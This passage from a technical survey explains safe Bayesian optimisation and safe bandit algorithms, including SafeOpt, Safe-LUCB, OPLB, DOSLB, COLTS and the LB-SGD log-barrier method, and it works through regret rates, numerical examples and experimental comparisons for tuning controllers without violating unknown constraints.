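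*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports that ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well, both on 50 random problems with two parameters and in tuning two gains for a simulated Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm. Max-value entropy search restricted to the safe set did badly when the objective and the constraint were unrelated, for the same reason that Safe-UCB gets stuck. Without the restriction, it violated the constraint hundreds of times as often as ISE-BO or SafeOpt.

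ISE-BO did better than SafeOpt in two harder cases. In one, the best setting lay beyond a stretch where the constraint was barely above the threshold, and SafeOpt crossed it quickly only with a suitable L. In the other, the noise was higher in one half of the search space. SafeOpt divided its trials about evenly between the halves, whereas ISE-BO took the noise into account and found better settings in the same number of trials. On this evidence, an operator with uniform noise and a working SafeOpt setup has little reason to switch, especially since ISE-BO's developers ran all the tests.

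The convergence proofs also cover fewer cases than the method does. The 2022 theorem shows that if the safe set stops growing, ISE eventually learns the constraint accurately throughout it, but does not guarantee how large the set will be. The 2024 paper proves that ISE-BO certifies the reachable set and learns the value of the best setting in it. That proof requires a finite set of settings and a simplified α_f, so it does not cover searching without a grid, which is the method's main practical advantage.

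### Recognising a stalled search

Suppose three more trials on the small grid give bounds of [0.6, 1.0] at setting 5, [1.5, 1.9] at setting 4 and [0.7, 1.1] at setting 1. Setting 3 is now the only potential maximiser, since its value is at least 2.0. Setting 1 is still an expander, because a true value of 1.0 or more there would certify setting 0 as safe. The bounds at settings 1 and 3 are both 0.4 wide.

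The SafeOpt theorem supports stopping once the largest width on either list is at most ε. With ε = 0.4, the search ends here and returns setting 3. With a smaller ε, SafeOpt would also test setting 1 again, because the results might certify setting 0 as safe. The slope limit implies that f(0) is at most 2.1, so those trials could gain at most 0.1 over setting 3. An operator can make this comparison by hand and stop early.

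The two lists and their widths also help to diagnose a search that has stopped making progress for other reasons.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No expanders after only a few trials | L is too high, the grid is too coarse or the seed has too little margin | Refine the grid or find another seed |
| No expanders, but wide bounds on the potential maximisers | The safe set has stopped growing and the best setting in it is still unclear | Continue with optimisation only |
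| The same few expanders again and again | The remaining margin is small compared with the noise | Reduce the noise or accept the current safe set |
| Nearly every safe setting is an expander | L may be too low | Check L before the next trial |

Lowering L or β would also restart a stalled search, but the safety guarantee holds only if the new values are valid.

A safe set that has stayed the same size for several trials may still grow. SafeOpt's safe set grows in steps, and the algorithm may need many readings at one expander before the next step. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm and β is 2, narrowing the bounds to 5 cm on either side of the mean takes about 16 readings at one setting. StageOpt's limit of 10 trials without growth could end expansion before then.

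Similar results in consecutive trials are an even weaker sign that the search can stop. Zagorowska and colleagues stopped their search when two successive trials had nearly the same settings and performance. With a loose tolerance, the search stopped after 4 trials at a cost of 6.4. With a tolerance a hundred times stricter, it ran for 25 trials and reached a lower cost of 3.4.

A GP's bounds can be narrow even when the model is wrong. With a fixed kernel, the standard deviation depends on where the trials were and not on what they measured, so the bounds narrow even if the readings contradict the model. SafeOpt's overlap rule provides one check. If the band at some setting was [1.0, 1.4] earlier and is now [1.6, 1.9], the two do not overlap, so at least one must be wrong. The operator should then stop the trials and re-examine the kernel, the noise level and β, because the safe set may already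 include unsafe settings.

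## The cost of safety in bandit problems

SafeOpt and StageOpt aim for a good final setting, so a trial along the way only has to be safe. A power company that sets electricity prices every day also needs each trial to perform well, because each day's price affects that day's costs. It has to earn money while it is still learning which prices are safe, meaning that the resulting demand stays within what the grid can carry.

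The score is now regret, the total shortfall from the best safe action over T trials. Bandit theory describes how fast regret grows with T, usually ignoring constants and logarithms. After 10,000 trials, regret is about 100 (0.01 per trial) if it grows like √T, and about 464 (0.046 per trial) if it grows like T^(2/3). At either rate, regret per trial shrinks towards zero as T grows.

### The linear case and Safe-LUCB

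Most of this theory assumes that reward and constraint are both linear. An action x is a list of d numbers, its expected reward is θ·x, and its expected cost a·x must not exceed a known limit c. The learner knows neither θ nor a. (In the notation used so far, g(x) = −a·x and h = −c.)

Linearity makes distant actions easier to judge. Suppose x is a single number and readings at x = 1 show a cost of 0.10 ± 0.01. The cost at x = 4 is then 0.40 ± 0.04, so with a limit of 0.5 the learner can certify x = 4 as safe without trying 2 or 3. Linear constraints on a convex set of actions also leave the safe actions in a single connected piece, so a better safe region cannot be cut off from the seed.

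*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) introduced an algorithm for this case called Safe-LUCB. In its version of the problem, the same unknown vector μ determines the loss and the constraint. The learner minimises the expected loss μ·x while keeping μ·(Bx) ≤ c, where the matrix B is known. It observes the loss but not the constraint value.

Safe-LUCB starts from an upper bound S on the length of μ. Since μ·(Bx) can't exceed S times the length of Bx, every action x for which Bx has length at most c/S is safe. These actions form the seed, and the algorithm picks randomly from them in its first T′ trials.

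It then estimates μ by least squares and builds a confidence region around the estimate μ̂:

C = {v : (v − μ̂)ᵀA(v − μ̂) ≤ β²}, where A = λI + the sum of xxᵀ over past trials.

Here λ is a small positive number that keeps the estimate stable. With a suitable β, the region contains μ throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. An action is certified if it meets the constraint for every v in C. Safe-LUCB picks the certified action with the lowest loss under the most favourable v in C, and updates the region after each trial.

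### Where the two regret rates come from

Without an unknown constraint, an optimistic learner can always choose the best action, so it chooses another only if that one looks at least as good. Safe-LUCB may have to pass over the best action because it can't yet certify that the action is safe. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the regret of safety.

The size of this loss depends on how far inside the constraint the best safe action x* lies, measured by the gap Δ = c − μ·(Bx*). After T′ random trials, the error in the estimated constraint is about 1/√T′. If Δ is positive and known, the learner can choose T′ large enough to certify that x* is safe for the rest of the run. The required T′ grows in proportion to 1/Δ² and only logarithmically with T. The remaining trials behave like an ordinary linear bandit, and regret grows like √T.

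If Δ is zero, x* lies exactly on the boundary and no finite amount of data certifies it. Each later trial may then lose about 1/√T′, so the total is roughly

T′ + T/√T′.

For T = 10,000, this gives 1,100 with 100 random trials, 928 with 464, and 2,224 with 2,000. If T′ is of order T^(2/3), both terms are also of that order, and no other choice of T′ gives a better rate. The same bound applies if Δ is positive but the learner doesn't know it.

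The faster √T rate applies when the optimum lies strictly inside the unknown constraint. With a linear loss and a convex set of actions, that point would also be the optimum without the constraint, so the faster rate is limited to problems where the constraint turns out not to matter. An engineer who raises a machine's speed until vibration reaches its limit gets the slower rate.

The constants can matter more than the rates. In one example with two parameters, the actions and μ have length at most 1, B is a rotation matrix, c = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and λ and δ are both 0.01. For a run of 10,000 trials, the formula requires about 3,200 random trials if the gap is 0.1 and about 12,800, more than the whole run, if the gap is 0.05.

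Amani and colleagues also propose a variant that estimates a lower bound on Δ during the random phase and ends the phase once it is long enough for that bound. In their simulation, its regret was close to that of a learner given Δ, but they did not prove a better rate for it.

### Learning without a separate exploration phase

The T^(2/3) rate is partly due to the proof technique. Safe-LUCB's later trials also provide information about the constraint, but each depends on the earlier ones, which makes their contribution hard to bound. Amani and colleagues therefore use only the random trials to bound the error in the safe set.

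*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm, OPLB, that avoids the random phase. Reward and cost depend on separate unknown vectors, and the algorithm observes both reward and cost. It needs one safe action with a known cost c₀ below the limit.

The proof relies on mixing the best action with the safe one. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the safe action costs 0.2, and the upper bound on the best action's cost is 0.6. The best action alone might exceed the limit, but the learner can certify a policy that plays it 75% of the time and the safe action otherwise, since 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. This policy loses a quarter of the difference in reward between the two actions. Once the upper bound falls to 0.51, the learner can play the best action about 97% of the time.

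An optimistic learner might still choose another policy over the mixture. OPLB prevents this by widening the confidence interval for reward by a factor of 1 + 2/(c − c₀), while leaving the one for cost unchanged. The highest optimistic reward estimate among certified policies is then always at least the reward of the true optimum. If the policy with that estimate is actually worse than the optimum, its reward must still be uncertain, and trying it reduces that uncertainty. The error at trial t is roughly 1/√t, so the errors over T trials add up to about 2√T. Safe-LUCB's bound is worse because it keeps the error in the safe set fixed after the random phase.

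OPLB's constraint is looser, however, because it limits the policy's expected cost rather than the cost of each action. A policy that plays actions costing 0 and 0.9 with equal probability has an expected cost of 0.45, which satisfies a limit of 0.5 even though half its rounds exceed it. If the actions form a convex set, the operator can play the average of the two actions, which has the same expected cost and reward, but this isn't possible when choosing between two drugs. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) covers both an expected-cost constraint and one that must hold with high probability in each round.

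Pacchiano and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't directly give the √T rate in Safe-LUCB's setting, except in special cases. But they report that Moradipari and colleagues proved a √T bound for that setting with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward vector at random and picks the best certified action for it. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) also describes a modified algorithm whose regret in the same setting is of order √T·log T.

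### The price of a small safety margin

OPLB's regret bound is proportional to d√T/(c − c₀), so it grows as the safe action's cost c₀ approaches the limit c. In the mixing example, if the safe action's cost is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the best action's share falls from 75% to 50%, and the factor that widens the reward interval rises from 7.7 to 21.

A small safety margin can multiply the regret whatever the algorithm, at least when the choice is among separate options, called arms. For K arms and T trials, Pacchiano and colleagues proved an upper bound on regret of order √(KT)/(c − c₁), where c₁ is the cost of the safe arm. Their lower bound, which no algorithm can beat, was only the larger of √(KT) and 1/(c − c₁)². With four arms, 10,000 trials and a margin c − c₁ of 0.1, the two bounds are about 2,000 and 200. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) narrows the difference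 with a lower bound that includes √T/ρ multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem, where ρ is the safety margin.

An operator who knows several safe actions should weigh both margin and reward when choosing which to supply. The bound in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) includes the factor 1 + D/m, where m is the safe action's margin and D is how much less it earns than the best action. A safe action with D = 0.5 and m = 0.1 gives a factor of 6, while one with D = 0.8 and m = 0.4 gives a factor of 3, even though it earns less.

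### Being optimistic about the constraint too

All these methods forbid violations. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, allow them and bound their total size:

V = the sum over all trials of max(0, a·xₜ − c).

Only positive excesses count, so the learner can't offset a dangerous action with earlier cautious ones, as it can with the reward floor in conservative bandits. Liu, Shi and Li (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, prove √T regret and zero violation after a time that doesn't depend on T. But Chen and colleagues class this as a limit on the aggregate, where later caution can offset earlier violations.

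DOSLB permits any action that is safe under at least one plausible constraint, whereas Safe-LUCB requires it to be safe under all of them. DOSLB then picks the permitted action with the highest optimistic reward. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and an action's constraint value is estimated at 0.7 ± 0.3. DOSLB may try the action, because the true value could be as low as 0.4. Once the estimate narrows to 0.7 ± 0.1, the action is excluded. DOSLB therefore can't keep choosing a badly unsafe action for long, and it needs no safe seed.

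Chen and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can keep both regret and total violation below order √T on every problem. In their example, the learner chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and wants it as large as possible, subject to ax ≤ 0.25, where the unknown a is either 0.495 or 0.505. The largest safe x is about 0.505 in the first case and 0.495 in the second. With noise of standard deviation 1, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 trials to tell the two cases apart. If it plays 0.495 throughout and the looser constraint is true, it loses about 100 in reward over those trials. If it plays 0.505 and the stricter one is true, its total violation is about 50. A method that permits no violations must accept the lost reward, so √T is also the best possible regret rate for strictly safe linear bandits.

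DOSLB allows constraint violations to keep regret low. Under a mild condition on the optimum, its regret over T trials is of order log²T and its total violation is of order √T. These rates are close in runs of moderate length. At T = 10,000, log²T is 85 and √T is 100, but at T = 1,000,000 they are 191 and 1,000.

In a simulation, the difference was much larger than these rates suggest. The task was to maximise x₁ + 2x₂ with known limits 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and an unknown limit of x₂ ≤ 0.5. Over 10,000 trials, Moradipari and colleagues' strictly safe method lost more than 7,000 in reward on average, or 35% of what the best safe action would have earned. DOSLB lost almost no reward, but it exceeded the unknown limit by a total of about 800, which is an average of 0.08 per trial, or 16% of the limit. The paper also describes this violation as almost four times smaller than the other method's loss,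 which would put the total nearer 1,800 and the average at 36% of the limit. Neither level of violation is negligible, and the comparison covers only one small problem.

Chen and colleagues defend soft limits because real thresholds are rarely sharp. A drop in liver-function score slightly over the permitted limit has nearly the same effect on a patient as one slightly under it. This argument is reasonable where harm grows gradually with the excess, but not where a small excess breaks a machine. The total violation also does not show how the excess is distributed, since a total of 100 could come from 10,000 trials that each exceed the limit by 0.01 or from 100 trials that each exceed it by 1. Chen and colleagues partly address this with a second bound, which shows that if excesses up to any fixed tolerance are ignored, the remaining violation grows only like log²T.

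### Making the methods practical to compute

DOSLB's exact rule is NP-hard to compute, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Chen and colleagues' approximation solves (2d)^(U+1) optimisation problems per trial, where d is the number of parameters and U is the number of unknown constraints. With ten parameters and three unknown constraints, that is 160,000 problems per trial.

Gangrade and Saligrama removed this obstacle in 2025 with COLTS, a family of algorithms that add random noise to the estimated reward and constraint vectors and find the best action for the altered problem. The algorithms couple the noise by adding one random vector to the reward estimate and subtracting the same vector from every constraint estimate. A draw that raises an action's estimated reward therefore also lowers its estimated constraint values, so with a fixed probability the true optimum looks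 feasible and at least as good as it is.

The resulting action may be unsafe, so the S-COLTS variant moves it towards a known safe action until it is certified safe. R-COLTS doesn't need a known safe action. It draws several noise vectors and keeps the most promising solution, but accepts some constraint violations. The table compares the methods, omitting constants and logarithms except in DOSLB's regret.

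| Method | Special knowledge required | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | A seed region, and the gap Δ for the faster rate | √T, or T^(2/3) if Δ is zero or unknown | None |
| OPLB | A safe action with margin m | d√T/m | None in the policy's expected cost |
| S-COLTS | A safe action with margin m | (1 + D/m)·√(d³T) | None |
| DOSLB | None | d²·log²T, divided by a problem-dependent gap | d√T |
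| R-COLTS | None | √(d³T) | √(d³T) |

"None" in the last column holds with high probability, and every method assumes limits on the noise and on the size of the unknown vectors. COLTS needs less computation, but its bounds are larger by a factor of √d, or about 3.2 for ten parameters. Gangrade and Saligrama do not remove this factor. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) proves better regret bounds for problems with more structure, such as those where the best action is well separated from the alternatives, and extends the approach to convex constraints.

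### Regret with Gaussian processes

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* extends Safe-LUCB's two phases to nonlinear functions with an algorithm called SGP-UCB. The algorithm first samples at random from the seed set, then applies GP-UCB to the settings whose lower bound on g meets the threshold. The random phase is meant to certify the best setting as safe before the optimistic phase begins, so that the search doesn't get stuck as Safe-UCB did.

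SGP-UCB measures regret against the best setting anywhere with g(x) ≥ h + ε, rather than against SafeOpt's reachable optimum. Because of the margin ε, the target always lies strictly inside the constraint, which is the easier case for Safe-LUCB. After a random phase whose length is proportional to 1/ε², regret grows like √(Tγ), where γ is the information gain for the reward function.

This regret excludes the operator's loss from staying ε away from the boundary. If that loss is about ε per trial, the total loss beyond that of ordinary GP-UCB is roughly 1/ε² + εT. For T = 10,000, the two terms are equal at ε ≈ 0.046, where each is about 464. This argument therefore gives the T^(2/3) rate again for regret measured against the true optimum.

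The seed requirement is the larger obstacle. For a squared-exponential kernel, the theory requires on the order of (d + log(T/ε))^d seed settings. With the values from the paper's experiments (d = 2, T = 500, ε = 0.01), that is about 164, ignoring constants, but those experiments had only 100 settings in total. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, likewise judge the approach best suited to simpler kernels, such as linear or polynomial ones.

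In experiments on 30 random problems, SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt when the seed set was large. StageOpt did better with a medium-sized seed set, and SGP-UCB did poorly with a small one. A version without the random phase did badly in every case, with regret growing almost in proportion to T. The random phase ended when the safe set had stopped growing for 20 trials, or after 100 trials at most, so the results don't test the length that the theory prescribes.

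### When safety is monotone in one variable

In some problems, raising one variable is known to increase risk. A higher dose of a cell-killing cancer drug is more toxic as well as more effective, and running a robot faster makes a task riskier. Losalka and Scarlett use this to simplify the search. They assume that an unknown function f(s, x) never decreases as s rises, that a pair (s, x) is safe to try if f(s, x) ≤ h, and that s = 0 is safe for every x. In a dose trial, s is the dose, x describes the patient and f is toxicity. The aim is to get as close to the toxicity limit h as possible without exceeding it.

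For each x, their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds the largest s at which the upper confidence bound on f equals h. It then tests the pair (x, s) where f is most uncertain. Suppose the toxicity limit is 0.3. For younger patients the upper bound reaches 0.3 at a dose of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and for older patients at a dose of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The algorithm therefore selects an older patient and a dose of 0.4 for the next test. It doesn't need a list of expanders, because testing at the limit both expands the safe set and brings f closer to h.

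Monotonicity also removes the problem of separate safe regions. If a dose of 0.7 is safe for a patient, so is every lower dose, and the search can climb from zero without crossing an unsafe stretch. If the function is continuous, the search can therefore reach every safe combination of x and s. In exchange, the operator must already know a whole line of safe seeds, s = 0 for every x.

Losalka and Scarlett measure regret as the sum over trials of h − f(sₜ, xₜ), the distance below the limit. A learner could keep regret low by finding the right dose for one kind of patient and treating nobody else. They therefore also prove that M-SafeUCB identifies nearly the whole safe region.

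If toxicity isn't monotone, the trials at certified doses are still safe as long as the confidence bounds are valid, because the algorithm checks the upper bound at the dose it uses. But the final map of safe doses could be wrong, because it includes every dose below the highest certified one, even those that the bounds alone would not certify.

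## Tuning many parameters at once

Most of the searches described so far tuned two or three parameters and checked every setting on a grid. A grid with 20 values per parameter has 400 settings for two parameters and 64 million for six. Many real controllers have six or more parameters. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a common type of electric motor controller with three pairs of gains that engineers must tune together.

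### Why grids fail

The first obstacle is computing time. If half of the 64 million settings are certified, SafeOpt's expander test must check about a thousand trillion pairs of settings. A grid with three values per parameter has only 729 settings, but they may be so far apart that SafeOpt cannot certify a neighbour from any reading.

The second obstacle is the number of trials, which a faster computer would not reduce. Suppose every parameter runs from 0 to 1 and each trial certifies all settings within a distance of 0.2. With two parameters, a trial covers about 12.6% of the space, so covering all of it takes at least 8 trials. With six parameters, a trial covers about 0.03%, so it takes more than 3,000.

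SafeOpt's convergence theorem has the same weakness. It guarantees nothing until the number of trials, T, is well above the information gain. For the squared-exponential kernel, the known upper bound on that gain grows like (ln T)^(d+1), where d is the number of parameters. Ignoring constants, T exceeds this bound after about 93 trials for two parameters and about 2 billion for six.

An operator can sometimes split the problem into smaller ones. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the controllers for a drone's three axes separately, with two gains each. The three searches cover 1,200 grid settings in total, compared with 64 million for tuning all six gains together. Splitting the problem this way works only if the axes hardly affect one another.

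### Keeping the GP and searching less of the space

The smallest change to SafeOpt is to replace the grid with a particle swarm. Each particle is a candidate setting, and the computer moves it towards the most useful settings that it and the other particles have found. The algorithm still tries only certified settings on the machine, so a poor swarm search doesn't make the trials less safe. However, the proof that the search will find the reachable optimum no longer applies, and the swarm doesn't reduce the number of trials that a large space requires.

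LineBO, which Kirschner and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches along one line at a time. It draws a line through the current setting, runs SafeOpt on that line, moves to the best setting found and repeats. Each line can follow a random direction, a single parameter or the direction in which performance seems to rise fastest. A line needs only about 20 grid values, however many parameters there are. Kirschner and colleagues used LineBO to tune up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, a particle accelerator, and increase its beam intensity under limits on safe operation.

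LineBO keeps SafeOpt's safety proof, but Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024) point out in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that LineBO's convergence proof covers only problems without constraints. With constraints, LineBO can get stuck at the boundary of the safe region. Suppose two parameters between 0 and 1 give a performance of 2x₁ + x₂, and the unknown constraint is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. At (0.5, 0.5), performance is 1.5. Raising either parameter alone is unsafe and lowering either alone reduces performance, so a search that changes one parameter at a time stops there. The best point is (1, 0), where performance is 2, and reaching it requires raising x₁ while lowering x₂. Only about one random line in ten through (0.5, 0.5) contains a direction that is both safe and better.

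The number of trials can also be a problem. Wang and colleagues report that LineBO often needs hundreds of iterations, and sometimes more than a thousand. At five minutes per trial, a thousand trials would take three and a half days of continuous running and wear out the hardware.

Their own method, SafeCtrlBO, is meant for controllers with 6 to 20 parameters. It changes the kernel so that the GP models the constraint as a sum of simpler functions. In the simplest version, the sum has one function per parameter:

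g(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d).

A reading then gives information about the first gain, whatever values the others had. However, this model misses cases in which two gains are each safe alone but unstable together. SafeCtrlBO therefore adds terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of parameters. These terms can represent such interactions, but they need data on more combinations.

In tests on a real motor, Wang and colleagues found that SafeCtrlBO reached good controller gains more efficiently than earlier safe methods. However, the number of trials their theorem requires for expansion grows like (β√d/ε)^d, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the tolerance. For six parameters, halving ε multiplies that number by at least 64. The expansion stage also tries only settings whose lower bound equals the threshold, which are the riskiest of the certified settings.

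HdSafeBO, which Wei and colleagues published in 2025, is designed for hundreds or thousands of parameters. It learns a mapping from the full set of parameters to a much smaller space and searches there, near the best settings found so far. Wei and colleagues tested it on simulated musculoskeletal systems, in which a controller must coordinate many muscles, and on electrical stimulation that produces movement in people. Its guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's because it limits the probability and total amount of violation but does not rule out violations over the whole run. The guarantee also depends on the mapping preserving distances. If two settings that behave very differently end up close together in the smaller space, a good reading at one can make the other look safe.

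### Replacing the global model with a barrier

Usmanova and colleagues' algorithm, LB-SGD, takes measurements only near the current setting instead of modelling the whole space, then moves a short distance in a direction that improves performance. It minimises a cost f₀(x) subject to constraints fᵢ(x) ≤ 0. In the notation used so far, f₀ is −f and fᵢ is hᵢ − gᵢ, so the safety margin is αᵢ = −fᵢ(x) = gᵢ(x) − hᵢ.

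The algorithm adds a penalty, called a logarithmic barrier, to the cost:

B(x) = f₀(x) − η·Σᵢ ln(−fᵢ(x)).

The weight η is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as any margin approaches zero. The gradient of B, which gives the direction of steepest increase, is

∇B(x) = ∇f₀(x) + η·Σᵢ ∇fᵢ(x)/(−fᵢ(x)).

The second term pushes the search away from each constraint's boundary with a weight of η/αᵢ, where αᵢ is the margin. With η = 0.1, the weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0.2 and 100 at a margin of 0.001.

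The barrier alone doesn't keep the search safe, because a long step could jump over it. LB-SGD therefore limits each step with a smoothness constant Mᵢ, an upper limit on how fast the gradient of fᵢ can change with distance. If θᵢ is the size of the constraint's slope along the step, a step of length s can raise fᵢ by at most

θᵢs + Mᵢs²/2.

The algorithm requires this to be no more than half the margin, αᵢ/2. Any step of length αᵢ/(2θᵢ + √(αᵢMᵢ)) or less meets the requirement. The full rule is

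x ← x − γ·g, with γ = min{ minᵢ [αᵢ/(2θᵢ + √(αᵢMᵢ))]/‖g‖, 1/M₂ },

where g is the estimated gradient of B, ‖g‖ is its length, and

M₂ = M₀ + 10η·Σᵢ Mᵢ/αᵢ + 8η·Σᵢ θᵢ²/αᵢ².

M₀ is the smoothness constant of the cost. The first limit on γ keeps the step safe, and the second keeps it short where the barrier's gradient changes quickly, since the search could otherwise overshoot and fail to converge.

For example, suppose the search on the two-setting problem above starts at (0.4, 0.4), where the margin is 0.2. The cost has gradient (−2, −1) and the constraint has gradient (1, 1). If we set η = 0.1 and ignore the known limits of 0 and 1, the calculation is as follows.

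- The barrier's gradient is g = (−2, −1) + 0.5·(1, 1) = (−1.5, −0.5), with length 1.58.
- The constraint's slope along the step is θ = 2/1.58 = 1.26.
- With M₁ = 1, the longest safe step is 0.2/(2.53 + 0.45) = 0.067, so γ can be at most 0.042.
- With M₀ = 1, M₂ = 1 + 5 + 32 = 38, so γ can be at most 0.026.

The smaller limit applies, and the search moves to about (0.439, 0.413). The margin falls from 0.2 to 0.147, well above the 0.1 that the safety rule requires. Later steps bring the search closer to the boundary until the margin is about 0.067. There the gradient becomes (−0.5, 0.5), so the search raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by equal amounts, moving along the boundary towards (1, 0). A search that changed one parameter at a time could not do this. Reducing η during the run lets the search get closer to the boundary.

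An earlier method, from *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019), instead used a Lipschitz constant L and limited the step to α/(2L). If the constraint's slope could reach 5 somewhere in the space, a margin of 0.2 would limit the step to 0.02, even where the actual slope is much smaller. The older method also works for functions with kinks, which LB-SGD's smoothness assumption excludes.

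LB-SGD's guarantee still depends on constants the operator must supply. Usmanova and colleagues argue that smoothness constants are often easier to estimate than Lipschitz constants, because a function's steepest slope can depend strongly on the size of the search space. But an engineer may find it easier to judge how fast clearance changes with a gain than how fast that rate itself changes. If the smoothness constant Mᵢ is set too low, a step can cross the boundary, just as LoSBO can certify unsafe settings if its slope limit is too low.

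### Estimating the gradient from noisy trials

If the operator can measure only values, LB-SGD estimates each gradient from trials close to the current setting:

Gᵢ = (d/n)·Σⱼ [(Fᵢ(x + νsⱼ) − Fᵢ(x))/ν]·sⱼ.

Here Fᵢ is a noisy reading, ν is a small distance, and s₁ to sₙ are random directions of length 1. Each pair of readings measures the slope in one direction, and the average over many directions approximates the gradient.

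The nearby trials must be safe too. The limit on ν is the same as for a safe step, except that it uses the constraint's full slope, because a random direction may point straight at the boundary. The operator has not yet measured that slope at a new setting, so they have to use an upper bound on it. With a margin of 0.2, M₁ = 1 and a slope bound of 5, ν can be at most 0.019.

Noise becomes a serious problem at small distances because the formula divides the difference between two readings by ν. It can add as much as 4d²σ²/(nν²) to the average squared error of the gradient estimate, where σ is the size of the noise. With ten parameters, σ = 0.1 and ν = 0.05, this is 1,600/n. The algorithm could need 1,600 pairs of readings at every step to reduce this error to about 1, which is still comparable to the gradients in the example. LB-SGD takes a new batch of readings at every step, whereas a GP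 reuses all earlier ones.

Noise also affects the measured margin, so the algorithm replaces it with a lower bound:

average reading of the margin − (σ/√n)·√ln(1/δ).

To limit the risk over T steps with m constraints, δ must be the accepted risk divided by (2m + 1)T. For a 1% risk over 100 steps with one constraint, the factor √ln(1/δ) is about 3.2. With σ = 0.1, a single margin reading of 0.2 gives a lower bound of −0.12, so the search can't move. An average of 0.2 over 16 readings gives a lower bound of 0.12.

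If the noise is normally distributed, σ in this formula has to be √2 times the noise's standard deviation. In this example, entering the standard deviation itself would make each lower bound about 20 times more likely to be wrong than intended.

### How the number of trials grows

Usmanova and colleagues proved limits on the number of trials needed to reach accuracy ε. The table omits constants and logarithms.

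| Problem | Steps | Trials | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | 1/ε³ | d²/ε⁷ | 128 times as many trials |
| Convex | 1/ε² | d²/ε⁶ | 64 times as many |
| Strongly convex | 1/ε | d²/ε⁴ | 16 times as many |

In a convex problem, every local optimum is also a global one, and ε is the difference from the lowest possible cost. Strongly convex problems also have curvature of at least a fixed positive amount everywhere. In a non-convex problem, the method guarantees only an approximate Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point. No small permitted move from this point improves the cost by much, but the point may still be a poor local optimum.

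Doubling the number of parameters multiplies these limits by four, whereas going from two parameters to four increases a grid with 20 values per parameter from 400 settings to 160,000. However, high accuracy requires many trials. For convex problems with known constraints, other methods need on the order of d²/ε³ trials, so at ε = 0.1, not knowing the constraints multiplies the number of trials by about 1,000.

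The omitted constants matter when there are many constraints. The proof guarantees that no margin falls below cη, where

c = ½·(l/(4L(2m + 1)))^m.

L is the Lipschitz constant, and l is a lower limit on how steeply all the constraints near the boundary rise in some common direction. If l is half of L, c is about 0.02 for one constraint and 0.00000002 for four. The required number of trials rises as c falls. If every parameter has an unknown upper and lower limit, m is 2d, and the proven bound is again exponential in the number of parameters. The search may do much better than this bound, since c describes the worst case.

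### Tests against safe Bayesian optimisation

Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with SafeOpt and LineBO on three synthetic problems, with ten repeats of each. For three or more parameters they used the swarm version of SafeOpt. The table gives the average computing time per run.

| Problem | Parameters | SafeOpt | LineBO | LB-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic cost, linear constraints | 2 | 4.3 s | 8.2 s | 0.4 s |
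| Quadratic cost, linear constraints | 4 | 212.5 s | 40.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Rosenbrock function, quadratic constraints | 2 | 27.0 s | 7.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Rosenbrock function, quadratic constraints | 4 | 63.0 s | 13.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Gaussian-shaped cost, one quadratic constraint | 2 | Not tested | 12.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Gaussian-shaped cost, one quadratic constraint | 20 | Not tested | 1,038 s | 2.7 s |

These times matter only if the trials are quick. If each trial takes five minutes, 200 trials take about 17 hours, so saving three and a half minutes of computing makes no practical difference.

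The number of trials matters more, and the results on that measure were mixed. With four parameters, LB-SGD needed fewer trials than SafeOpt and LineBO on the quadratic problem. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long curved valley, it did better than SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO. With 10 and 20 parameters, LineBO did poorly when the optimum lay on the boundary, but LB-SGD solved the problem. When the experimenters loosened the constraint so that the optimum lay well inside it, LineBO was efficient again.

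The quadratic problem also had very little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, while the margins at the centre of the safe region were between 0.5 and 0.7. LB-SGD therefore needed only about half as many measurements per step as there were parameters. By the error formula above, noise 100 times larger would require up to 10,000 times as many measurements for the same accuracy. The tests support using LB-SGD when measurements are precise and the optimum is on the boundary, but they don't show that it would beat a GP method on a noisy machine.

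### Tests in reinforcement learning

Usmanova and colleagues also applied LB-SGD to policies with about 588,400 parameters. They used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and gave the robot only camera images as input. The constraint was a limit on expected cumulative cost.

Estimating gradients from nearby trials would be infeasible at this size, since d² is about 350 billion. The experimenters instead combined LB-SGD with LAMBDA, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and computes gradients from simulated episodes. The results therefore show that the barrier can handle large policies when gradients are available, but not that black-box search can.

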